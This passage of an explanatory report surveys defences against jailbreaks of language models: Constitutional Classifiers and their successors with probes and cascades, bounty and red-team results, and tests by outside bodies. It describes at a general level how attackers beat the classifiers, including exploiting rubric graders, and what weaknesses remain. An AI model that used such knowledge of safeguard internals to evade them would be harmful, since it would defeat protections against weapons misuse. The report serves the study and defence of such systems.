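The project took little effort compared with the work on images. According to Shlegeris, about six people worked on it at first and four by the end, though more than 100 contractors also labelled text. Within about a year, the team had a filter that cut ordinary failures 800-fold with almost no loss of quality, mostly because the task was formulated so that the system could reject anything doubtful and try again.

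Resistance to attack improved far less. The time a contractor with tools needed to defeat the classifier doubled, which was a real gain, but it started so low that it was still under half an hour. Raising it to a 40-hour week would require between six and seven more doublings. Nobody knew whether each would take about as much work as the first, or whether the easy gains were already gone.

The result is also only weak evidence that the problem is intractable. Ziegler argued in the dmz post that the team had made too many poor choices for its failure to count as a clean negative result. He thought it showed that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily "while making lots of mistakes", but showed little about easier tasks and better execution. That is a fair reading of one project with a small model and only three rounds of training. However, it leaves open what would count as failure,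 because almost any disappointing project has mistakes that its team could blame.

Redwood's methods do not seem to have led directly to the safety classifiers that developers later put around language models. Shlegeris asked whether the paper had helped with Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers and learned that it had little influence. But the AI Security Institute later used attacker time as a measure in its tests of language models.

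## Constitutional Classifiers, the 2025 defence against jailbreaks

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also surround a language model with separate classifiers, but they target a much rarer kind of failure than Redwood's filter did. Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks that would give a novice detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A jailbreak that makes the model swear or gets one vague answer about a dangerous chemical does not count as a failure.

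"Constitutional Classifiers" found that defending a usable product against universal jailbreaks "is tractable". FAR.AI had reached a very different conclusion in 2023. The evidence came from two tests on different systems. People spent two months attacking an early prototype, and then a program attacked an improved version. Anthropic also let the public attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025.

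### How the system works

Sharma and colleagues first tried training the model itself against jailbreaks that had worked, much as adversarial training does with images. What the model learned did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from prose to computer code. So they left the model alone and trained two classifiers to check what goes in and what comes out:

1. Write a constitution, a list in plain English of the kinds of content to block and to allow. The chemical weapons version blocks help with making or acquiring the most dangerous chemicals covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. It allows high-school chemistry and questions about common medicines.
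2. Ask a helpful-only model, which developers train to answer everything, to write requests in each category and replies to them.
3. Translate and paraphrase these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Add ordinary harmless conversations collected from contractors.
5. Train one language model on the examples to judge prompts, and another to judge replies.

The list of allowed content includes some harmful requests that have nothing to do with chemistry, such as how to make a fake ID. The classifiers are supposed to let these through, although the main model may still refuse them. Without examples from the allowed list, a classifier has trouble distinguishing mustard from mustard gas. Adding these examples improved robustness by more than 40%.

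The input classifier reads the whole prompt and can block it before the model replies. The output classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token it estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

This affects how the output classifier has to be trained. Suppose its estimates for three tokens are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2. In use, the reply would have ended at 0.9, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. But training on the highest estimate alone corrects the classifier at only one token per reply, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended the two:

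p = (1 − ω) · σ(z_T) + ω · max σ(z_t), over all tokens t up to T

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score after token t, and σ converts it to a probability. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Cutting off a reply is useful only if it happens before the user sees harmful information. In a check on 10,000 attacks, the improved system blocked 96.7%, but in 1.17% it stopped the reply too late.

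The classifiers caught more attacks when Sharma and colleagues used larger models, added training data or rewrote that data in more ways. Ziegler had blamed Redwood's disappointing results partly on a small model and too few examples of attacks, and the classifiers' improvement suggests he was right.

### Two months of attacks on the prototype

Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, most had some experience of jailbreaking, and 183 became active. The active participants knew the system's general design and tried to get it to answer ten CBRN questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten, and paid out $95,000 in total.

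The usual figure of 3,000 hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based it on usage logs and the hours that 69 participants reported, so it may be too high if people overstated their effort.

Language models graded the answers. For each question, the researchers collected five replies from a helpful-only model and had a language model turn them into a rubric, a list of topics that a full answer would cover. An attacker's answer passed if it covered at least half as many topics as a helpful-only reply usually did. For one question, the rubric had 12 topics and helpful-only replies covered 9.2 on average, so the pass mark was 5.

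None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions well enough to pass, although nine passed on more than six. When graders required as much detail as a helpful-only model's reply, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six, even with all their reports combined.

Sharma and colleagues read the best reports and concluded that the attackers had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. Many high-scoring answers were long and full of general technical detail, so they matched topics on the rubric without explaining how to do anything dangerous. Their high scores would make the system look weaker than it was. But the rubric can also be too strict, because an answer that gave only the one step an attacker was missing could fail for covering too few topics.

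Simon Willison, a software developer with a widely read blog, raised a different objection. He thought that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps in the defence (Willison, 2025). The bounty results partly support him. At the half-detail standard, four reports had passing answers to even the hardest question, and more than 30 had them to the easiest. Together, the reports contained a passing answer to every question. Such gaps matter less for the novice Anthropic had in mind than for an expert stuck on a single step.

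One report did seem to answer all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply, so they did not count it. Excluding the report is fair if the aim is to measure the classifiers, but an attacker doesn't care which part of a system fails, and other products could have similar bugs.

The prototype resisted attack partly by refusing many requests. At the thresholds it used, it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Alex Robey, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who took part in the bounty, said it often refused basic, harmless questions about biology and chemistry, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article. Redwood's system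 could replace a rejected sentence with another, but a chatbot that refuses a harmless question leaves the user without an answer, so nobody could have sold the prototype as it was.

### The improved version and what it cost

The improved classifiers were smaller, used a much longer list of allowed content, and covered only chemical weapons. To test them, Sharma and colleagues used a program to generate prompts about ten chemical weapons questions by combining known jailbreaks with ways of rewriting text. They kept only prompts that worked on a helpful-only model. Of these, 5,681 used methods missing from the classifiers' training data.

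Anthropic tested 10,000 prompts, according to its announcement of the work. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time when Claude had only its usual safety training, and 4.4% of the time when classifiers were added. To count as a success, a reply had to cover about a quarter of the usual topics, a lower bar than in the bounty, but the grader also had to agree that it answered the original question.

A 4.4% success rate would not stop an attacker who can keep trying. If each prompt had an independent 4.4% chance of working, an attacker who tried 100 different prompts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but this calculation shows why Sharma and colleagues cared more that no single rewriting method got answers to all ten questions.

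The test also used a fixed set of prompts. Some were written to get round classifiers, but nobody adapted them to how these particular classifiers responded, so the test was not a full adaptive evaluation. Many image defences did well against fixed attacks before somebody broke them.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a random tenth of the bounty prompts on several systems:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
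|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with ordinary safety training | about 14% |
| Same model plus the input classifier | 2% |
| Same model plus both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is probably low because participants had changed the questions so much that even a model with no restrictions often gave nothing harmful. Ordinary safety training made little difference to the remaining attacks, while the classifiers stopped most of them. The improved classifiers let through even fewer than the prototype, but participants had written these prompts to beat the prototype.

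The improved system refused 0.38 percentage points more of a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant, but the same rate would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million. This figure is for chemical weapons only. An improved version covering all CBRN weapons had a false refusal rate of about 1.74%, which is more relevant to a company that wants protection against all four kinds.

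People who ask about chemistry would notice the classifiers much more. They blocked:

- 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models
- 3.4% of real users' chemistry questions, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused without them
- 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions

Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as models improve, but a working chemist would have had good reason to use another product in the meantime.

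The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Almost all of the increase came from the input classifier. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, the average input was about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600, so inputs made up around 97% of the tokens the classifiers processed.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers for chemical weapons content. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions, one at a time. By Anthropic's count, 339 people took part, spent about 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages.

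Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two. On 9 February Jan Leike of Anthropic announced that somebody had cleared every level but that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder (2025) reported. Four days later, Anthropic's final results credited one participant, a team of two, with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another jailbreak borderline because its author had to supply parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two participants used methods that did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

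The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although a company could normally update them in response to attacks. On the other hand, participants had only a week, and Anthropic offered no money until the third day.

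The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that regrading with a better procedure would have changed the result of 0.26% of all submissions. Most people whose submissions it refused tried again, and Anthropic regraded the attempts of the two participants who had passed seven levels but not the eighth. So these errors probably did not change the outcome.

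### What thousands of hours can show

Suppose that attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every H hours. The chance of finding none in T hours is then e^(−T/H). For the bounty's 4,720 hours, this chance is 5% when H is about 1,600. The bounty is therefore good evidence that universal jailbreaks of the prototype would take more than about 1,600 hours each to find on average, but it can't distinguish a rate of one every 2,000 hours from there being none to find.

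The demonstration produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If testers had found universal jailbreaks in the prototype at the same rate, the bounty would still have had a 28% chance of finding none. The two results are therefore compatible, even before allowing for the differences between the systems. Software testing has a similar rule that if a system has run for some number of hours without failing, in conditions typical of its real use, the evidence supports only about an even chance that it will run as long again without failing.

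Assuming a steady rate is also generous, because people learn. The 183 participants spent 4,720 hours in total, about 26 each, and one expert working for all those hours would probably get further. Sharma and colleagues point out that participants earned money as soon as they reached half the usual detail, so they had little reason to look for something more powerful.

Sharma told MIT Technology Review that Anthropic was not claiming the system was bulletproof. The aim was to make jailbreaks take so much effort that many people would give up. By that standard, one universal jailbreak in thousands of hours is a good result if each attacker has to find their own. But someone who finds one can post it online, and then nobody else has to look for one.

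*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could turn testing hours into an estimate of risk. The developer measures how many harmful requests each tester gets answered over time, and combines this with estimates of how long would-be attackers would keep trying. The estimate is cautious only if the testers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and have enough resources and reason to try hard. The requests must also resemble what real attackers would need, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in the product.

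The bounty met the condition on skill fairly well but failed the condition on safeguards, because the prototype was far stricter than anything Anthropic could release. Clymer and colleagues also want testing to continue after release, with the developer watching social media for new jailbreaks and buying them on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice.

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to try to connect their results to real harm. In the model, making a weapon takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed. Each step has a 95% chance of success with full help and a 50% chance with half the detail. Based on the best participant in the bounty, they assumed that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full help 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, for an average chance of 77% per step. The chance of completing all 50 steps falls from about 8% with full help throughout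 to about two in a million.

Nearly all of this effect comes from assuming that attackers get only one attempt at each step. If they could notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, about 88% would finish with full help and 7% with the classifiers in place. The classifiers would then cut the share who finish by a factor of about 13, rather than tens of thousands. Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative and say that real novices would probably recover from some errors.

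### Who ran the tests, and against what kind of attacker

The attackers were outsiders, but Anthropic chose the questions, selected the participants, built the graders and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because its policy allows it to release models with dangerous capabilities only if it has adequate safeguards, and it hoped these classifiers would help it meet that requirement. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that third parties either gather the evidence about a safeguard or assess the evidence a developer has gathered. The bounty meets this recommendation because third parties gathered the evidence. Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the Institute itself tested other prototypes, but Sharma and colleagues thank them without reporting what they found. To its credit, Anthropic published the 44% refusal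 rate, the programming error and the universal jailbreak from its demonstration.

Every attacker in these tests had only black-box access, without the weights of Claude or the classifiers. That is realistic for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. The results don't carry over to a model whose weights are public or stolen, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

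Anthropic later retested the first-generation design with the classifiers set to refuse only about 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of real chatbot use. Cunningham and colleagues report in their paper on the system's 2026 successor that attackers sent 695,000 queries and found 13 attacks that got passing answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions. Four of these attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own estimates. That average excludes attackers who found nothing, and answers again needed only half the usual detail to pass. Still, several people found universal jailbreaks within days at a refusal rate that a company could accept. Redwood's final classifier had lasted 26 minutes against a contractor with software tools, who needed to cause only one failure rather than find an attack that worked on eight questions.

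## Later layered defences and tests by outsiders

Anthropic's researchers studied the attacks that had beaten the 2025 classifiers and redesigned the system in response. Cunningham and colleagues described the result, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. It refuses about one request in 2,000, and Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. Outside groups have tested the safeguards of several companies, with much more uneven results.

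### Reading the reply together with the request

The 2025 system used one classifier for the request and another for the reply. Neither evaluated the two together, so an attacker could succeed by making each look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It checks the request, then uses the request as context to check the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. The team reused the old input classifier and found that it worked well without special training.

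Attacks that got past the 2025 system also tended to make the model less competent, and so less useful to a novice making a weapon. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice science questions correctly, but it scored 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. The big difference between the two attacks worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find others that weakened the model less.

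The team then paid people to attack the exchange classifier, as it had for the 2025 design. In the 2025 test, 13 attacks answered more than five of the eight CBRN questions and so counted as high-risk vulnerabilities. Attackers found two such vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier, using about a third as many queries. One worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair because it ran a larger model over the replies.

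### A cheap check first

Most traffic is harmless, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes compute. The team's next design was a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier about three times its size. Only the larger classifier can refuse, so the small one can be overcautious without annoying users.

If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the small one uses a third of a unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, because the small one passes on about 10% of traffic to the large one. The small classifier accounts for about three-quarters of that average. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut compute to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used.

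In the bounty, attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier, and none of the five worked on all eight questions. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A bounty may therefore end without a universal jailbreak simply because the people who could find one did not take part.

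### Probes on the model's internal activity

The small classifier still used most of the compute, so the team looked for something cheaper. As a language model writes, its layers produce long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations from all the layers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A high score z means that the exchange looks harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

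Training the probe is harder, because each training label covers a whole exchange and the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate all the way through the shared opening. The team made two changes to prevent this. They averaged the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token could not raise the alarm, and they weighted the loss at each position t by

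exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ), summing over all positions s,

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is very costly. That suits the way the system works, since a single alarm ends the reply.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had kept out of the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

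Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers. The probable reason is that the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. A classifier works from the text, while the probe works from the protected model's own activity, and the two agreed less about which attacks looked dangerous than the two classifiers did. The final system blends their scores:

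z = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system refuses whenever the blended score z is above 0. If an attack scores −2 on the classifier but 3 on the probe, the blended score is 0.75 and the system refuses. If the probe also missed the attack and scored it −2, the attack would succeed. The blend can also prevent false alarms. A harmless chemistry question that scores 2 on the probe and −4 on the classifier gets a blended score of −0.7, so the user gets an answer.

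Anthropic also says that a model's internal activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. This is plausible when the attackers are customers, who cannot see the activations. Nobody in these tests had the model's weights, which would have allowed white-box attacks on the probe.

In the final system, the probe replaces the small classifier, so it also determines which traffic reaches the larger classifier. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 times as much as the system refuses. This is a wide margin, but an attack that looks harmless to the probe never reaches the larger classifier.

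### One serious vulnerability in 1,736 hours

Researchers who design attacks with full knowledge of a defence have defeated most of the published defences for language models. Good results on a fixed collection of attacks, such as the 7,000 exchanges, are therefore weaker evidence than results against people who can adapt. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no attack that got passing answers to all eight questions.

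| System | Compute, relative to 2025 design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and almost 30 times less than the 2025 design.

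The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the 2025 design, attackers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. The final system also cannot be distinguished from the two-stage cascade on these numbers. Across all three newer systems, however, attackers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the 2025 design. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 20. The comparison is rough because the systems protected different versions of Claude and the team changed the questions and payments partway through.

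Under the steady-rate calculation used for the 2025 bounty, 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak implies, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least about 580 hours on average. The equivalent lower limit for the 2025 prototype was about 1,600 hours, but that prototype would have refused 44% of real traffic.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month in which the team ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the original system, which had refused 0.38% more conversations than an unguarded model. Most of that drop came from resetting the threshold, since the 2025 design refused only 0.073% with the threshold used in the later tests. Still, 0.05% is low, equal to 500 queries in a million, some of which may have been real attempts at misuse.

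### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse that gave answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This took 10 minutes of expert time on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

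The testers succeeded in both cases, and had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. They also required more of an answer than Anthropic's bounties did, where half the detail was enough to pass. So the 40-fold increase shows that attacks came to take more effort but remained well within an expert's reach.

The increase also depends on what was already public. The testers needed only 10 minutes for the earlier system because they could use a known weakness, but they had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. Two systems are too few to establish a trend. The AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take much longer than its experts.

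Protection varied greatly between developers. Some recent systems could be broken with simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. The testers attributed this mainly to how much effort each company had put into building and testing its defences. More capable models were hardly any safer. In data from a public contest, GPQA scores explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

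### Other developers

OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier decides whether an exchange is about biology, and one that uses more compute then examines those that are. Anthropic's first stage also uses little compute, but it looks for signs of harm instead of a topic. Both approaches save compute by running the second stage on only a small share of the traffic.

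In July 2026, FAR.AI, which had rated the tractability of robustness as low to medium in a 2023 post, compared four developers' safeguards. Testing all four models under the same conditions, it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI put the gap between developers at a hundredfold in its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It also proposed a minimum standard made up only of defences that at least one developer already uses, so weaker companies could meet it without inventing new ones.

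In May FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, and reported even worse results in *Security Stress Test* (2026). Low-skill attacks on the model's built-in safeguards succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. A jailbreak published for the previous version still worked without changes.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests for attacking AI models, tests new models on a private set of attacks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the OpenAI model and 12 on the Google one. A single success is much less than a universal jailbreak, and the model's developer may notice someone who keeps trying.

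Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another ranking in December. Models earn credit both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a model cannot do well by refusing everything. The attacks are common techniques, however, so a good score has the same limitation as a good AutoAttack score for an image classifier.

### Fable 5 and the cost of caution

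In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, with classifiers covering cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy it by training another model on its answers. It released the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which makes a false alarm much less disruptive for the user. This is a little like Redwood's system, which generated another sentence when its filter rejected one.

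Anthropic could therefore be stricter. Its classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, and on average the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, according to the system card, Anthropic's published report of the model's test results.

An outside bounty on the cyber safeguards produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One partner tried harmful single-message requests with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing period before the launch. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

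Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the researchers got past the safeguards but gained only dangerous abilities that they could have found elsewhere.

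Anthropic says its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a small failure lets through something harmless. Ziegler had recommended a similar safety margin after the Redwood project. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model, and Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on the problem in the month before launch.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks others. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

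Anthropic later relaxed some of the restrictions. An August update cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September Anthropic reported that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, although it had kept a wider margin for cyber requests because the new model was more capable. It also reported finding no "critical severity" jailbreak, a weaker claim than finding no universal one.

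Outsiders had less opportunity to check this. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute did not help test the model before release, the first time it had been left out of testing an Anthropic model. Anthropic's own results may be accurate, but the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in systems that companies had already tested themselves.

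### Deciding what counts as a break

The disputes over Fable 5 were partly about definitions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model with prompts alone soon after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. In image research, anyone can check whether an attack stayed inside the perturbation ball and changed the label, but judging a jailbreak requires the two sides to agree on how harmful an answer is.

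Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first point, and a universal jailbreak posted online would score high on the second and fourth. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the companies also hoped to agree on a standard definition of a universal jailbreak. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating system modelled on the one security researchers use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A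 shared scale would make companies' results easier to compare, as long as outsiders do some of the scoring.

### Unprotected topics and open weights

The strongest results apply only to the topics that the classifiers cover. Constitutional Classifiers++ was built to block help with CBRN weapons, and its success does not mean that the same model would resist requests for help with, for example, fraud. The AI Security Institute usually found it much easier to jailbreak models on topics other than biological misuse. Even on protected topics, some models answered a few harmful requests without any jailbreak.

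A company cannot always solve this by adding classifiers for more topics. It can refuse questions about how to make a biological weapon without losing much, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask them. But people who defend software routinely look for vulnerabilities in it, and the answers that help them can also help attackers. Classifiers for a topic like this can flag legitimate work, as happened with the false alarms on ordinary coding requests to Fable 5.

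Like the 2025 system, the later ones do not protect a model whose weights are public. Anyone who has the weights can switch off the classifiers, cheaply remove the model's training to refuse, and keep using an old copy after the developer fixes a weakness. The AI Security Institute's testers broke the safeguards on open models very quickly. They also saw early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning certain dangerous material by leaving it out of the training data, but did not yet know how precise or effective this would be.

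The AI Security Institute therefore sees safeguards on the most capable models mainly as a way to give society time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. In late 2025 the Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, even a perfect safeguard on a closed model would keep a dangerous ability out of most people's reach for less than a year, unless developers find a way to protect open models too.

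## How the image problem and the jailbreak problem differ

The best CIFAR-10 classifiers still get about a quarter of the test images wrong when an attacker can make changes a viewer would barely notice. Attackers who could type anything they liked needed a day or more to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. So an attacker's freedom to choose inputs can't be the only thing that makes a defence hard to build. The table compares these two problems and Redwood's, which has something in common with each.

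| | Image classifiers | Redwood's injury filter | Universal CBRN jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property to guarantee | The right label for every image in the ball | No sentence that describes a new injury | No single strategy that gets detailed answers to most weapons questions |
| Allowed inputs | Images close to a test photograph | Any story text | Any text |
| Attacker's access | Weights and full design | The classifier's score | Replies only |
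| Number of tries | Unlimited | Unlimited | Many in tests, but a company can ban a customer who keeps trying |
| May the system refuse? | No | Yes, and it then writes another sentence | Yes, but the user may get no answer |
| Can the defender patch it? | No, the test is on a fixed model | Between rounds | At any time |
| Measure of success | Robust or certified accuracy | Minutes per failure, and text quality | Expert hours per universal jailbreak, false refusals and extra compute |
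| Tolerated failure | None in the ball | None | Isolated harmful answers |

### Bans and quick fixes

A company that runs its own model can close the accounts of people who keep sending harmful requests. Some attacks depend on sending many similar prompts until one works, and *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that providers could spot this pattern. Bans can't explain Anthropic's test results, because Anthropic invited people to attack. Participants in the public demonstration sent about 900 messages each on average. The tests did not measure how much protection bans would add.

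Rapid updates can't explain the demonstration's results either, since Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Updates did help between versions, because Anthropic designed its 2026 system around the attacks that had beaten the 2025 one.

Patching favours the defender only if finding a new attack takes longer than fixing the old one. Carlini had the code for Sabre, an image defence, and could run PGD, so each fix delayed him by almost no time. A jailbreaker without the model's weights may have to repeat a search of many hours after each fix.

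### Secret weights

Hiding the weights is necessary for these defences but not enough. All the developers that FAR.AI compared in July 2026 ran their own systems, yet the cost of a jailbreak differed a hundredfold between them.

Secrecy also protects language models more than image classifiers. An attacker can change a colour value slightly and check whether the classifier's scores move in the right direction, but words can't be changed by small amounts. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) noted in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that automated attacks often failed even against undefended language models, and that human attackers did better. In contrast, an image attack with no limit on the size of the change nearly always succeeds.

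This advantage may not last. The AI agents in *Claudini* have since written better attack algorithms than any that researchers had published, although those algorithms need access to the model's weights.

### What refusal is worth

A chatbot can decline to answer, while a standard image classifier has to give every image a label. Researchers tried to give classifiers the same option by building detectors that reject suspicious images. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten of these methods and bypassed all of them.

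Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the option to reject can't help much. He defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on a photograph x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within ε of x, either gives the right label or rejects. Rejecting x itself counts as an error, so a detector can't qualify as robust by rejecting everything.

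Suppose someone has a detector that is robust at 8/255. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that is robust at 4/255:

1. Run the detector on the image x̂ that arrives. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the images within 4/255 of x̂ for one that it accepts.
3. Use the detector's label for that image. If the search finds nothing, guess.

The attacker moved the original photograph x by at most 4/255 to produce x̂, so x is one of the images in the search, and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image, x′, that image is within 4/255 of x̂, which is within 4/255 of x, so x′ is within 8/255 of x. The detector never gives a wrong label that close to x, so the answer is right. Coding theorists use the same argument to show that a code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

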